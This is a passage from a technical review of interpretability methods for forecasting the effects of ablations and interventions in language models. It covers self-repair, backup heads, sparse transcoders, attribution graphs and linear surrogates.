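| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
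| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

Head 9.9 has the largest PIE in the network, but ablating it lowers performance only a little because other heads compensate for most of the loss. Ablating 9.6 slightly improves performance, and its NIE ranks 142nd out of 144. By contrast, restoring head 5.5 alone has almost no effect, because it only passes information to heads that are still responding to the altered prompt, but removing it from a working network lowers performance by more than a logit. Ranking heads by NIE undervalues the Name Movers, and ranking them by PIE misses eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name. These are averages, and for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, PIE varied from prompt to prompt by more than its mean.

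A negative interaction does not show which other heads are involved, so it is not enough to identify a backup. Wang and colleagues described four of their eight Backup Name Movers as behaving like Name Movers, and all four have negative interactions. Yet when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the three Name Movers, the effect of ablating heads 10.10, 10.1 or 9.0 changed by at most 0.02. Among the other backups, the effect of 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and 11.2 went from harming performance by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

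The disagreement may come partly from differences in method. Wang and colleagues identified backup heads by what each head wrote directly to the output, and they replaced activations with averages. The newer study measured the full effect of ablating each head and used activations from individual prompts instead. Either way, to predict which heads will compensate, a forecaster has to test them together with the heads they might replace. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that the single-head interactions can narrow this search, but they do not expect these interactions to eliminate the need for it.

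### How researchers discovered self-repair

Wang and colleagues described the first well-documented case, the Backup Name Movers, in 2022. They suspected that dropout was responsible. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which would favor networks that have backup components.

*The Hydra Effect* ruled out dropout as a necessary cause in 2023 by studying a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without it. The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual statements to complete and compared each attention layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the answer's logit if nothing later changes. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated and the outputs of later layers can change as a result.

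In most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. It was expected to be at least as large, since an ablation also deprives later layers of information. After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the most likely answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

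At some layers, the compensation was also roughly linear in the direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line explained 92% of the variation. A researcher could therefore have estimated the compensation at that layer from the undisturbed run, although *The Hydra Effect* did not test the line on new prompts. Early and late layers showed no such relationship.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text, whereas earlier work had studied whole layers on factual prompts. It defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. On a million tokens, the paper found self-repair for many heads in later layers, across several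 model families and sizes.

The amount of compensation, however, varied greatly from token to token. Later components might compensate for almost none of a head's ablation on one token and more than all of it on another, so that ablating the head improved the prediction. For some heads with a strong direct effect, that effect had no clear relationship to the result of ablation. A rule such as "later components restore 70%" would therefore poorly predict the effect of ablation on any particular token.

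Some of the repair came from the rescaling that the network applies to the residual stream before computing the logits. Ablating a head usually makes the stream shorter, and the rescaling then enlarges what remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If ablating the head increases the amplification by 2%, the logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. It falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect, but they regard the figure as a rough indication.

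Another part of the self-repair came from a few MLP neurons that normally oppose the ablated head. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. In a layer of 11,008 neurons in one Llama model, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different prompts involved different neurons. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

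### Ablations as doses

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the opposing neurons are the general case and that much apparent repair follows a simple rule. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, swapping just one or two "core" MLP neurons to their values on the paired statement reduced the gap between the right and wrong answers by 53% to 57%.

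The researchers place every possible replacement value for a core neuron on one scale:

λ = (replacement value − midpoint) / (normal value − midpoint)

The midpoint is halfway between the neuron's values on the two statements. A dose of λ = +1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, which removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the value from the partner statement.

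Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Zero ablation on the true statement is a dose of (0 − 4) / (6 − 4) = −2, which reverses the signal and makes the statement look falser than the false one. But on the false statement, it is a dose of (0 − 4) / (2 − 4) = +2, which strengthens the existing signal. Mean ablation gives a dose closer to 0 on average, but individual prompts can receive very different doses. For IOI, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs for head 9.6 and on 8% for head 9.9.

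Ahmad and colleagues then measured how the contributions of later units vary with the dose. A unit here is a neuron or a direction in the output of an attention head or MLP block. At each dose, they gave the unit the value it would take on the partner statement and recorded how much support for the right verdict was lost. Within the natural range of the core's activations, where λ lies between −1 and +1, most units roughly follow an affine law, meaning a straight line with an intercept:

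contribution = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution at a dose of 0, and the slope γ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit is a relay if its slope is positive, meaning it passes on the core's signal, and a counterweight if its slope is negative, meaning it opposes that signal.

One neuron in the Qwen model has an intercept of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. Its line gives a contribution of −2.95 in the undisturbed model, −1.79 when the core is neutral and −0.63 when the core is fully reversed. The neuron works against the right answer in all three cases, but less strongly when the core is neutral or reversed. Someone who compared only the first two values might mistake this weaker opposition for a backup compensating for the core.

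Of 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers selected units whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not apply to the rest of the network.

### How much self-repair the affine law can forecast

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them without refitting on the contributions measured at +½ and −½. The lines explained 91% of the variation at these new doses in Llama, 90% in Qwen, 80% in Gemma and 65% in Mistral. To fit this well, they needed separate intercepts for true and false statements. With a single intercept, the R² in Mistral was −0.41, meaning the lines predicted worse than each unit's average would have.

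The held-out doses lay between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve should predict fairly well. A quadratic through the same three points had less than a sixth of the line's squared error, after weighting for measurement precision. The test therefore shows that the responses are smooth and nearly straight, but not that they are exactly affine.

The law usually fails beyond the natural range, where only 10 of the 68 units stayed on their lines. For the Qwen neuron, the line predicts a contribution of 1.7 at a dose of −3, but the measured values were 2.9 on true statements and 3.2 on false ones. At −7, it predicts 6.3, but the measured values were 4.1 and 4.7. Because the prediction was too low at the first dose and too high at the second, a single correction factor would not fix both errors.

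Within the range, researchers can use the law to forecast some self-repair because a counterweight is already active before the ablation. It responds within the core's natural range, so a few mild interventions are enough to estimate its slope. The forecast change in its contribution is γ × (λ − 1). Before a mean ablation, a researcher could calculate the dose for each prompt from the core's activations and forecast each unit's response. By contrast, the backup in the earlier example adds nothing while A stays between 5 and 11, A's range on ordinary inputs, so no intervention within that range can reveal it.

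Forecasting the network's final output is harder because the contributions of different units can overlap, so summing all 68 would again run into the problem that separate effects do not add up. In models with two core neurons, changing both together at a low dose shifted later units by more than the sum of the shifts from changing each neuron alone.

The model's weights can be used to partly predict which units will respond most. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction a core neuron writes to the residual stream matches the directions each later unit reads. This alignment had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of the slope, depending on the model. It can be computed without an intervention, but it does not show whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay.

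In the IOI circuit, Ahmad and colleagues dosed Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 using pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged. Seven of the ten later heads also followed the law, all as counterweights. Negative Name Mover 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, and the next steepest was −0.127.

An eighth head, 11.10, at first had a curved response, which the line forecast poorly because the model left out head 10.7. Head 11.10 was responding to the Name Movers largely through 10.7. When the researchers included 10.7 in the swap, the response of 11.10 became almost straight, and the R² of its line rose from 0.41 to 0.97.

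Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup behaviour reported in this circuit is the release of opposition that was already there. Their results support this much better for head 10.7 than for the four backups that most resemble Name Movers. Of those four, only 10.10 followed the law, with a slope of just −0.018. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 had no reliable slope, and 9.0 is in the same layer as the dosed heads, so it could not respond to them. Exchanging the names is also a mild change, of the kind that produced small interactions in the rank comparison, so some backups may become active only under a more drastic ablation.

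### Scoring sets while holding other components fixed

Another way to deal with compensation is to prevent it during measurement. *Slaying the Hydra* does this with a method from the philosophy of causation. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, so comparing the outcomes with and without her throw shows no effect. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws.

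In a network, the researcher patches one set of components and pins some later ones, called witnesses, to the values they had before the patch. In the backup example, pinning the backup at zero and then changing A from 5 to 0 lowers the output by 5 instead of 1. Researchers usually don't know which components to pin, so the method averages over many random choices of patched sets and witnesses to get a witness-integrated effect. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, adding witnesses raised the Name Movers' score from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowered the backups' score from 0.74 to 0.60.

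The witness-integrated score better describes which heads contribute to the output in the undisturbed network, but it predicts the effect of an ordinary ablation less well, because the backups are then free to respond. For forecasting, scoring sets of components is mainly useful for finding those that have to be removed together.

Trying every set is impossible, so the researchers built JuntaLearner to learn which sets are worth testing. It gives each attention head an adjustable score and draws sets that favour high-scoring heads. It then patches each set and uses gradients to raise the scores of heads in sets with large effects. The sets shrink during training, for example from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1 in GPT-2 small. A large set can include a head together with its backups, and the smaller sets help show which members matter.

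*Slaying the Hydra* measures how necessary a circuit is with a score called "kill", which is the damage from patching the circuit's heads divided by the damage from patching every head. A second score, "net", subtracts the average damage that the same patch does to other tasks. The table averages both scores over 15 model-task combinations and over circuits of up to about 25 heads, with more weight on small circuits.

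| Method | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising of single heads | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.36 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner gained only 0.01 in measured necessity over patching heads one at a time. The 0.03 gain in the top row is optimistic, because the researchers chose each task's settings using the same scores they report. JuntaLearner's lead over EAP is larger, but exact single-head patching beats EAP by nearly as much, so most of the lead comes from avoiding EAP's gradient approximation and little from accounting for interactions.

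Pinning heads as witnesses helped less than the rock-throwing example might suggest. The default settings for all three models pin no heads. A statistical model fitted to the training runs predicts that pinning every eligible head would lower all the scores on GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it would raise the net score but lower the kill score. Training on shrinking sets of heads improved the predicted scores on all three models, compared with training on single heads throughout.

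JuntaLearner's clearest advantage is its speed on large models, because the computation it needs does not grow with the number of heads. On the slowest task for Llama 3.1 8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately. But on the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than exact patching.

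## Replacement models built from sparse features

An attention head or MLP block is easy to ablate, but it usually does many unrelated jobs. Replacement models swap the network's MLP blocks for a much larger set of smaller units called "features", only a few of which are active on any one token. Ideally, each feature has a single recognisable job, and the connections between features let a researcher forecast the effects of changing one. These forecasts can fail because the features only approximate the MLP outputs and, even when the approximation is close, may compute them differently from the original blocks.

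### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

Language models seem to represent many more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several of them. A sparse autoencoder uses its dictionary of directions to separate the concepts:

activation = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + error

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each a is its strength, which is zero for all but a few features. The error is the part that the active features do not reconstruct.

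This describes what an activation contains, but not how the network computes the next one. If one feature enters an MLP block and another comes out, the block's nonlinear neurons lie between them, and the effect of the first on the second depends on everything else entering the block. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to do the block's job. It takes the block's input x and predicts its output y:

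a = σ(E x)
ŷ = D a

The encoder E computes how strongly each feature responds to the input, σ sets weak responses to zero, and the decoder D adds up the output directions of the active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and easy to interpret as sparse autoencoders.

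Researchers rarely know which features a network uses, so *Sparse Transformer* (2026) built one whose MLP outputs are sums of a few known vectors. A transcoder trained on this network had a normalised error 3.8 times lower than a sparse autoencoder's. The average cosine similarity between its directions and the true ones was also 52.6% higher. Ordinary networks may not have such a set of vectors to recover.

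### Features that write to many layers

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept can appear as a new feature in layer after layer, because networks often keep strengthening information that they will need later. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, used cross-layer transcoders to merge such repetitions. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

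aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)
ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

Here l is the layer, and D₁→ₗ converts the features of layer 1 into their contribution to layer l. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above the feature's threshold and otherwise outputs zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features.

Merging makes explanations much shorter. For an analogy about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. The per-layer version included a path of length 7 with only Copenhagen features.

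Replacing all the MLP outputs with their reconstructions gives a complete replacement model. Anthropic's largest one for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes easy cases, so every match was also a correct answer.

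The choice of prompts and models can greatly change such a figure. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on prompts from its own memory tasks. In *DifFRACT* (2026), researchers replaced all 32 MLP blocks they studied in the image generator FLUX.1 schnell. The new images kept the original composition and object placement but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

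### A copy that is exact on one prompt

Small reconstruction errors in early layers compound because they change the inputs to later layers. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original network on the prompt, record the difference between each true MLP output and its reconstruction, and add these differences back as constants. They also freeze the attention weights and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values from that run.

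The local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input. The exact match is therefore not evidence that the replacement will respond correctly to an intervention.

Suppose an MLP output is 5 and the transcoder predicts 4, so the local replacement model stores an error of 1. An intervention then lowers the true output to 2 and the transcoder's prediction to 2.5. The local replacement model still adds 1, giving 3.5, so it predicts a fall of 1.5, which is half the true fall of 3.

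Freezing attention has a different drawback: the forecast misses any effect that comes from changes in the attention weights. Suppose a head's matching scores for two earlier tokens are 2 and 0, which give them attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If their values are 10 and 0, the head outputs 8.8. An intervention that lowers the first score to 0 without changing the values makes the weights equal and reduces the output to 5. With frozen attention, the forecast stays at 8.8.

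A local replacement model's match to the original can depend heavily on its error terms. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compared the two models' next-token probabilities on 10 samples. The KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, averaged 0.0014 with the error terms and 46.96 without them. The first figure is close to zero by design. Without the error terms, the transcoders barely modeled the network on those samples.

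### Forecasts from an attribution graph

With attention and rescaling frozen, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. The input to each feature is then a simple sum, which researchers draw as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output logits. The edge from a feature s to a feature t is

edge = activation of s × weight from s to t

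The weight combines every direct route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

Suppose s has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to t, so its edge is 3. Another feature contributes 1 and an error node contributes 0.5, which brings t's total input to 4.5. If t has a threshold of 2, it is active. Ablating s removes 3 from the total and leaves 1.5, so the graph predicts that t will switch off and that anything that depends on t should change.

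Anthropic tested forecasts of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku with the sum 36 + 59. The graph contained one path that handled the last digits and others that estimated the size of the answer. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. This fits the graph, since the answer stayed about the same size and took the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the final 9 should give 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

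The graph correctly predicted which path would be affected but was less reliable about the exact result. The strength of an intervention is also hard to choose in advance. For an acronym prompt, reversing one group of features had little effect on the answer, and the researchers had to set the group to minus five times its original value to see an effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that even when the features play the expected roles, intervening on them captures the mechanism only partially.

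Connections between features can also help to choose a target for steering. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a test with 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates and was scored so that 0 meant it always put the right one first and 0.5 was expected from guessing. Its average score was 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activated each feature. Adding the later features that each candidate tended to influence improved the average to 0.381, and also adding the words that each candidate directly promoted improved it to 0.355. The test was small, and even the best score was much closer to guessing than to perfect.

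### How much of the graph rests on errors

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher can see what it influences but not what caused it, and has no basis for forecasting how it would change. Ameisen and colleagues studied a scrambled request for malware that Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

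Two scores measure how much a graph depends on errors. Both use the absolute values of the edge weights, rescaled so that each node's inputs sum to 1. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from sources other than errors, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error.

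If a logit gets 75% of its input from a feature, that feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt, and errors supply the rest of both inputs, completeness is 0.75 and the replacement score is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. Adding a second feature to the chain, with the same 75% share, would leave completeness at 0.75 but lower the replacement score to 0.42.

On a representative prompt about patent interviews, Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders had a completeness of 0.78 but a replacement score of 0.37. The cross-layer transcoder's shorter paths could explain most of this gap. Raising each completeness score to the power of the corresponding path length in the capital-city example gives about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the two replacement scores.

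A better way of choosing active features raises the scores a little. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained four cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B. Their method keeps the 360 strongest features for each token across all 36 layers. The three alternatives were a limit of 10 features in each layer, a limit shared across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU with a penalty.

| Method | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
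|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Limit per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Limit per batch | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Limit across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features. So a graph can score well partly because it has more paths through it. The scores are also measured on the network without any intervention. A high score means that a forecast relies less on errors that are held constant, but testing whether the forecast is right requires intervening on the network.

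Zhuo and colleagues used Anthropic's selection procedure to choose the 100 prompts in this comparison. They kept a prompt only if the model predicted the next token correctly but not with near-certainty, and if that token was rare and had not appeared earlier in the prompt. The last condition removes many cases where the model copies a word from the context. Copying depends heavily on attention, so the filter leaves out prompts on which frozen attention is likely to be most misleading.

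### Anthropic's tests on its 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs against interventions on the original network. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the relative change in the activations of later features. The graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects.

This is good evidence that the graphs can identify which later features an ablation will affect most. But the measure of influence has no sign, so the researchers compared it with the absolute size of each effect, and a rank correlation ignores the scale of the forecasts. Some agreement was also nearly guaranteed because, with attention frozen, fixed weights determine the direct effect of one feature on the next. Predicting indirect effects through other features is the harder part of the test.

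Other studies have checked whether forecasts get the sign of an effect right. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tested the 40 strongest edges between layers in graphs for 300 held-out conversations. The predicted sign was right in at least 95% of cases on every graph. The correlation between edge weights and measured effects fell as conversations grew from two turns to six, probably because longer texts allow more of the indirect effects that a linear forecast leaves out. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that gradient-based forecasts matched the sign of an ablation's effect far more often than probe-based ones.

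In a more demanding test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original network and to the local replacement model, then compared how the whole pattern of activations changed in each. They call the degree of agreement mechanistic faithfulness. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 0.36, however the replacement model's prediction is scaled. Most of the error therefore came from the prediction's direction, and rescaling it would hardly have helped.

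Agreement became much worse over further layers. The predicted direction gradually became less accurate, while the predicted size of the response could be far off, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that the frozen rescaling factors are the cause. In the original network, a disturbance that lengthens the residual stream also makes later components scale it down, but the local replacement model doesn't make this adjustment. Per-layer transcoders predicted the direction about as accurately. Their normalised error was lower one layer after the change, but it then grew slightly faster in the largest ones.

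For this comparison, the researchers froze attention in the original network too. The change therefore could not affect attention in either network, so the test could not detect errors from leaving such effects out. Someone who steers or ablates a feature in normal use does not freeze attention, so forecasts may be less accurate than these figures suggest.

The graphs also show only features that are active on the prompt. Inactive features can become active after an ablation and compensate for it, which is one form of self-repair. The local replacement model can activate new features in response to a change, but a forecast based on the graph alone will omit them.

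### Putting attention back

Ameisen and colleagues give two examples in which frozen attention makes a graph nearly useless. In the first, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The graph attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". In the second, the model answers a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature marking the correct option, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

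An explanation of attention has to deal with pairs of features. A head's matching score is the product of a query from one position and a key from another. If both come from sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σ (strength of feature i at the first position × strength of feature j at the second × weight for the pair)

With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 feature interactions for every head and pair of tokens. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used such interactions to explain attention patterns and added them to attribution graphs. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for a smaller description by splitting the space in which queries and keys are compared into a few interpretable parts. A head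 attends strongly when its query and key line up within one of these parts.

Explaining an attention score is still not enough to predict the attention weight, because the weights at each position must sum to 1. Lowering the score for one token raises the weights of all the others, so predicting any weight requires the new scores for every token the head could attend to.

Researchers have also tried replacing or simplifying attention layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces an attention layer's heads with a much larger set, only a few of which are active on each token, much as a transcoder does for an MLP block. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the network further so that it uses less attention. In ten attribution graphs, 90% of the attribution came from 16.1 times fewer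 pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained GPT-2 than in the original. Its graphs are easier to read, but they describe the retrained network, and an intervention might have a different effect in the original.

### A transcoder that memorises

Even a perfect reconstruction does not guarantee correct forecasts. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two neurons per input:

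|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Most inputs are zero, and the others take random values between −1 and 1. When Olah trained a transcoder on such data, it recovered almost exactly the right features. He then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly. At a rate of only 5%, the transcoder learned an extra feature of the form

output = p × max(0, λ(p · x) − b)

where p · x is the sum of the first three inputs. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the feature gives max(0, 3 − 2) = 1 on p and so produces the right output, (1, 1, 1). On an input with a single 1 it stays off. One active feature does the work of three, which the sparsity penalty rewards. The original network has no special mechanism for p.

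If the first input changes from 1 to 0.5, the network's output becomes (0.5, 1, 1). The memorised feature gives max(0, 2.5 − 2) = 0.5, so if no other feature becomes active, the transcoder's output is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The transcoder wrongly predicts that the second and third outputs will fall too, an error that no test on p itself would reveal.

In Olah's experiments, memorisation required both repeated data and pressure for sparsity, and their product determined how much occurred. Both conditions exist in practice, since language models are trained on many repeated texts and transcoders are trained to be sparse. The real model may itself have memorised a text, in which case a feature for that text would be correct.

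### Matching responses as well as outputs

The mistake shows up in the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output responds to a small change in each input. Near p, the first three rows and columns are:

| | True network | Memorising transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Second output | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Third output | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah's remedy is to penalise the transcoder for the squared difference between the two Jacobians, as well as for errors in its outputs. Here six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing full Jacobians for a large model would take an enormous amount of computation, but the penalty can be estimated with much less by multiplying the difference between the Jacobians by a random vector and taking the squared length of the result. If the vector's entries are randomly +1 or −1, the estimate in this example is 12 a quarter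 of the time and 4 otherwise, which averages to 6.

With this penalty, the memorised feature disappeared, but some of the others remained slightly distorted. Olah describes the result as very preliminary and gives ways the penalty could fail. A transcoder could match the Jacobian by using features that are barely active but have large weights. A perfect match may also be undesirable, because if a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian will contain small responses unrelated to that concept.

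Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how well existing transcoders match the Jacobian of a real model. They treated the two tables as long lists of numbers and calculated their cosine similarity, which would be 0.58 for the table above. For a transcoder in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3. Nearly all of this agreement came from features that closely copied a single MLP neuron. The other features alone reached about 0.05.

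The figure is low partly because it includes the small responses that Olah would not try to match. It also covers every direction in which the input could change, whereas Anthropic changed activations along selected or random directions in a different model. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether Jacobian agreement predicts accuracy under larger interventions. But in a case study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B, only the neuron-like features had strong causal effects. Ablating their contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

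They also found that more accurate reconstruction does not always give a better replacement model. Keeping only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B and adding a learned linear correction changed the model's predictions less than using transcoders did, even though the transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately. So some of what the transcoders captured had little effect on the model's predictions.

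### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

Some researchers argue that training cross-layer transcoders rewards a particular kind of unfaithfulness. Suppose layer 1 of a network computes B from A, layer 2 computes C from B, and all three are 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise. A faithful description has one feature that reads A and writes B, and another that reads B and writes C. But a cross-layer transcoder can reconstruct both layers perfectly with a single feature that reads A and writes both B and C. If someone then sets B to 0, C falls to 0 in the network, but the single feature still predicts 1. The partial model Y = 3A failed the same way when B was held at zero.

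The single feature is also cheaper. Anthropic's penalty for an active feature is proportional to

tanh(c × length of its decoder vectors joined together × activation)

where c is a constant and tanh levels off towards 1 for large values. With c = 1 and decoder vectors of length 1, two separate features cost 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. The joined vectors of the single feature have length √2, so it costs tanh(1.41) = 0.89. Adding the two lengths instead of joining the vectors would raise this only to tanh(2) = 0.96. A fixed limit on the number of active features has the same bias, because one feature uses up half as much of the limit as two.

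Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. In the per-layer graph for the capital-city analogy, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of this, so it is unfaithful to the extent that the original network works this way.

They also defend the merging on the grounds that a single feature is a simpler description when several layers only strengthen the same information. With per-layer features, if the dictionary lacks one feature in a chain, the researcher cannot trace the computation any further back. The two kinds of transcoder have similar directional accuracy, which is some evidence that merging does little harm overall, although an average could hide serious errors on computations with several distinct steps.

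Zhuo and colleagues' results are mixed evidence that skipping is the dominant strategy, which would probably put most active features in the first few layers. Their transcoder could place its 360 features in any layer, and for most of layers 10 to 22, where MLP outputs are hardest to reconstruct, it put 12 to 14 in each. But layer 3 received 13.8 despite being easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. Features from earlier layers helped reconstruct the final ones, which could be a result of skipping or of legitimate merging.

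Shabalin and Piotrowski studied two open cross-layer transcoders for small models. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They read this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly merged the work of several layers might also resemble no single neuron. A more direct way to distinguish the two explanations would be to change an intermediate value such as B in the original network, without freezing attention, and check whether C changes.

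## Surrogates that forecast steering and patching without running them

Transcoders predict a network's responses by describing its parts. A surrogate only has to predict those responses accurately, so it may reveal almost nothing about which heads or neurons produce them.

Suppose a layer turns a push of 1 along some direction into a push of 2. In one network, a single head adds the extra 1, while in another, one head adds 4 and a second subtracts 3. A surrogate that stores only the number 2 forecasts steering equally well for both networks, but it cannot predict that switching off the second head in the second network would raise the result to 5.

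### Following a push through the layers

In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) built surrogates of this kind for GPT-2 models. They treat the layers as steps in time and track the residual stream at the prompt's last token, holding the stream at all other tokens fixed. Holding it fixed loses no accuracy when the push is at the last token, because earlier tokens don't attend to later ones and so are unaffected by the push.

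They approximate each layer by its Jacobian. GPT-2-large has 1,280 numbers in its residual stream, so a full Jacobian has about 1.6 million entries per layer. The surrogate keeps only 32 directions. The first is the steering direction for a concept such as toxicity, which is the difference between the average activations on toxic and non-toxic texts. The other 31 are directions into which the layers tend to carry a push along the first. Each layer of the surrogate then follows the rule

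r at the next layer = A × r + B × u

Here r is the disturbance in 32 coordinates, u is the strength of any push added at this layer, and A and B are small matrices calculated for the prompt.

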